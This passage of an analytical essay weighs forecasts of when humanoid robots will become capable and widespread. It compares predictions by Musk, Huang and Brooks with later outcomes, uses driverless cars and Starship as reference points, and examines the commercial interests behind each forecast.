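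Breakthroughs are often hard to recognize when they happen. In 2007, JPL's landing method was mathematics for a future Mars mission, and few people would have identified it as what reusable rockets lacked. The method that humanoid robots need may likewise already exist in a laboratory. If so, the remaining work is development, even though it doesn't look that way yet.

A better test is whether more spending brings steady improvement. Companies could train several versions of a model on increasing amounts of touch data, then count how often each one turns a key, opens a tight lid or washes a wine glass without breaking it. If the success rate kept rising towards the level customers need, money would be the main constraint. If it levelled off well below that, Brooks would have a much stronger case that robots need a method nobody has found.

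## Forecasts by engineers, and how earlier forecasts fared

The people who build these machines know things that aren't in published tests, so their predictions count as evidence. But their predictions about humanoids differ by a decade or more, partly because they are predicting different things, and nearly all of them have money at stake. Most of their predictions whose dates have passed were too optimistic, including those of the best-known sceptic.

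### What Musk was ranking

Musk's view that Starship is harder than Optimus carries weight because he runs both programmes, though he gave it almost in passing. An interviewer mentioned his experience with factories and asked how Optimus compared with Tesla's cars. Musk said Optimus was harder than any of them, and the conversation moved on to Starship.

The commonly quoted line, "only Starship's harder", comes from Sri's news report. The transcript in The Singju Post doesn't have the word "only". It seems to mix up the speakers at that point, but either way, an interviewer placed Optimus somewhere between a Model X and Starship in difficulty, and Musk agreed. The word "only" matters because it would make Optimus harder than Falcon 9 too, and the transcript doesn't compare the two.

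Musk didn't specify whether he meant a first working robot, mass production or a robot that can do anything, but the rest of the interview suggests that he meant all three. He said humanoids still lacked hands as good as a person's, an AI that understands the real world, and production in very high volume. He expected each robot to cost $20,000 to $25,000 to make once Tesla was building a million a year. So he was probably ranking the difficulty of a finished product, including its factory, which is a harder goal than a few working prototypes.

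He was referring to fully reusable rockets, which he called a candidate for the most difficult engineering project ever. His ranking therefore supports the idea that full reuse is harder than a humanoid, though he had finished neither project. It doesn't show how a humanoid compares with a reusable booster. He also said that Tesla was struggling mainly with hardware at the time, whereas people who argue that humanoids are harder usually point to software and contact physics.

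### Forecasts with different finish lines

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made at least three forecasts in about a year. He expected factories to be using humanoids widely in less than five years, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). When asked in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to match human ability, he answered, "This year," TechSpot (2026) reports. Two months later, he predicted that robots would be everywhere in three to five years, according to the investment site Longport.

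The table below compares Huang's forecasts with three by Brooks about robot dexterity. Brooks's March 2025 forecast is one of five ten-year predictions he has promised to review every year, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2025 | Wide use in factories in less than five years |
| Huang | January 2026 | Human-level ability in 2026 |
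| Huang | March 2026 | Robots everywhere in three to five years |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040 |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Robot hands in real use still "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036 |
| Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years to the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity |

Some of these forecasts could come true together. Factories could be full of humanoids carrying boxes by 2030, and robot hands could still be poor in 2036. The forecasts conflict over profitable robots with minimal dexterity, and Brooks hasn't defined "minimal". If the bracket-sorting robot at Mercedes-Benz paid for itself by 2030, most people would say he was wrong, but he could reply that sorting brackets takes no dexterity. He evidently doesn't count the robots made by his earlier company, Rethink Robotics.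 It sold thousands of upper-body humanoids with simple grippers, and one of them ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory.

Brooks gets to ten years by adding up the time needed to work out what to teach a robot, the years needed for a solid laboratory demonstration, and the further years needed for a product. He thinks today's robots learn the wrong thing, and from the wrong data. Most learn to go straight from what they sense to what they do next, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 already follows something like a plan, since it chooses a step in words before it moves, but it doesn't use touch to make that choice.

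A contract can be a clearer forecast than an interview. GXO's trials of Apptronik's Apollo robot will show definitively whether it can do each warehouse task, and both companies will lose money if they have misjudged it.

### Are humanoids like self-driving cars?

Matthias Plappert, who worked on OpenAI's robot hand, has said general humanoids are like self-driving cars, "but actually much harder". The comparison is useful because driverless cars also looked nearly finished for a long time. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks) describes a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

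The date this comparison implies depends on which stage humanoids are thought to have reached. If Figure's tests in 30 homes are equivalent to Brooks's 2012 ride, humanoids would reach Waymo's current position in about 2040. If the tests are closer to the 1987 drive, the date would be about 2065.

There are good reasons to think a general humanoid is harder. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* points out that homes and construction sites vary far more than highways. A household robot also has to touch things all day, while a car should touch only the road. And an ordinary car can record its driver's exact steering and braking, which gives engineers the commands as well as the pictures, but there is no such record when a person washes dishes.

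In other ways the robot's task is easier. A driverless taxi has to be about as safe as a human driver from its first trip, and it can't try again after hitting someone. A robot can fold a towel slowly, drop it and start over. Its maker can also begin with one job in one factory, so a humanoid that only sorts brackets is probably easier to build than a driverless taxi. Plappert's "much harder" is still convincing for a general-purpose humanoid.

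Waymo's experience also shows the limits of relying on remote helpers, as 1X plans to do with its home robot. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and many of the cars sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, and stopped cars blocked junctions. A company with 1,000 household robots could manage with a few helpers if the robots got stuck at different times, but a faulty software update could leave them all stuck at once.

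### How Musk's dates turned out

In January 2025 Tesla aimed to build several thousand Optimus robots that year (Fortune, 2025). In March, Fortune reported that Tesla had scheduled ten "legions" of them for production. At about 5,000 soldiers per Roman legion, that would be roughly 50,000 robots, more than the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026. By September 2025, *As EV sales continue to plummet* (Rogelberg, 2025) was describing production delays. Tesla began what it calls early production only in 2026, so it almost certainly missed the 2025 target.

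Musk did better with Starship. In September 2025 he predicted that SpaceX would recover the upper stage in 2026 and demonstrate full reusability by catching both stages. By November 2026 SpaceX had caught both, though not on the same flight, and had not yet reflown an upper stage. Brooks had been more pessimistic in his January scorecard, written when Starship had never reached orbit, saying that conflicting requirements would "doom Starship to a very long development process".

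Musk's longer-range forecasts for SpaceX have been much worse. The company planned to land cargo on Mars by 2022 and did not. He was most accurate about a rocket that was already flying and only a year from its goal. That is a reason to trust his view of Tesla's current problems with robot hands more than his production targets for several years ahead.

Huang's forecast of human-level ability in 2026 has also failed, with less than a month of the year left. In November, Nvidia's head of robotics, Deepu Talla, said in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"[인터뷰]* (Kwon, 2026) that self-driving cars and mobile factory robots had reached early commercial use, but that very precise work with five fingers needed considerable further research because the robot's "brain" wasn't good enough.

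### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked them every year since. When he published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026, 19 were still open, none due before 2030. He concludes that he did well but was slightly too optimistic.

His good score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than". He predicted, for example, that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as bathing and getting out of bed, before 2028. A prediction like that fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so someone who expected nothing ever to happen would get a perfect score on predictions of this kind.

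Brooks's few predictions that something would happen by a certain date are a better test, and in those he has tended to expect things too soon. He thought two American companies would launch people into orbit by 2022, but the second didn't do so until June 2024. He expected space-tourism companies to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused flights. He did better with AI, predicting that the next big idea after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027. Language models became that idea in 2023, though he hadn't known what it would be.

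Brooks also grades his own forecasts, and some of his grades are debatable. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many of Waymo's passengers would say they already use one. Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely, and that a Waymo recently left him somewhere other than his house after he spent 20 minutes with customer support.

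A scorecard also leaves out anything the forecaster didn't predict. Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when Brooks made his list and 582 times eight years later, the largest change in either field during those years. He admits that he didn't foresee such fast growth, but it doesn't count against him because he had made no prediction about it.

His descriptions of current robots have proved less accurate than his forecasts. In January 2026 he wrote that the available humanoids had done no practical work, couldn't recharge themselves, ran for minutes rather than hours and needed a person to pick them up after a fall. By then, Figure 02 had spent ten months loading parts at BMW, Scientific American had described a robot from the Chinese company UBTECH that swaps its own battery, and manufacturers were advertising running times of several hours. Controllers that enable a fallen robot to stand up again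 appeared within the year. Someone who underestimates what robots can do now will probably also overestimate how long the next advance will take.

### Do lessons from AI software carry over?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress, except company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. If robots followed the same pattern, Huang's forecasts would be more accurate than Brooks's.

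Brooks argues that they won't, because hardware spreads more slowly than software. A company can copy a program for free, but it has to build each robot, find suppliers for the parts and send someone to repair it. He thinks even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and gives Linux as an example. AI chatbots spread far faster, so his estimate is too high for some software, but his argument about hardware doesn't depend on it.

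One forecast he attacks shows what the difference means in practice. The head of a humanoid company predicted that 10 percent of American households would have a humanoid by 2030. There are about 130 million households, so that is 13 million robots. The industry is on course to ship about 50,000 in 2026. To reach 13 million in the next four years, shipments would have to grow by a factor $g$ each year such that

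$$50{,}000\,(g + g^2 + g^3 + g^4) = 13{,}000{,}000$$

which gives $g \approx 3.7$, even if every robot went to an American home. Shipments did nearly quadruple in the year to the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint, but from a very low base and mostly to shows and laboratories. For comparison, Brooks calculates that Falcon 9's launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology.

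The lesson from AI seems to apply to a robot's software. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, completed most of Holson's household challenges sooner than he had expected. Better models can also write control code and recognize more objects without any change to the robot's hardware. But a better model can't shorten a test of whether a hand survives a year of work. A company can learn more by testing 100 hands at once, but the test still takes a year. Forecasters are therefore likely to underestimate what robots can do in demonstrations, as they did with AI, and to overestimate how many will be doing paid work.

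### What the forecasters stand to gain

Musk has said that Optimus will make up about 80 percent of Tesla's value, which gives him a reason to promise it soon. Nvidia also has an interest in humanoids, because it sells the chips that train and run robots. Brooks has the opposite interest. His company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why they should fund it if humanoids will take over most jobs in two years. Robust AI's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* presents him as "Chief Humanoid Skeptic". In the rocket industry, Richard Bowles was selling expendable launches when he dismissed reuse as a dream in 2013.

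None of this makes a forecast wrong, but a statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's commercial interest. Talla says that five-fingered robots need more research, even though his employer wants to supply that market. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, similarly told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

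Musk, Huang, Talla and Brooks give different dates, but all treat skilled hands as the hardest part of a humanoid. Their interests conflict, so this agreement is stronger evidence than any of their dates. They disagree about the cause. Musk blames the mechanics of the hand, and Huang adds the lack of touch. Talla blames the robot's brain, while Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. If Musk is right, the remedy is mostly better engineering, but if Talla or Brooks is right, a robot with perfect hands would still be unable to use them skillfully.
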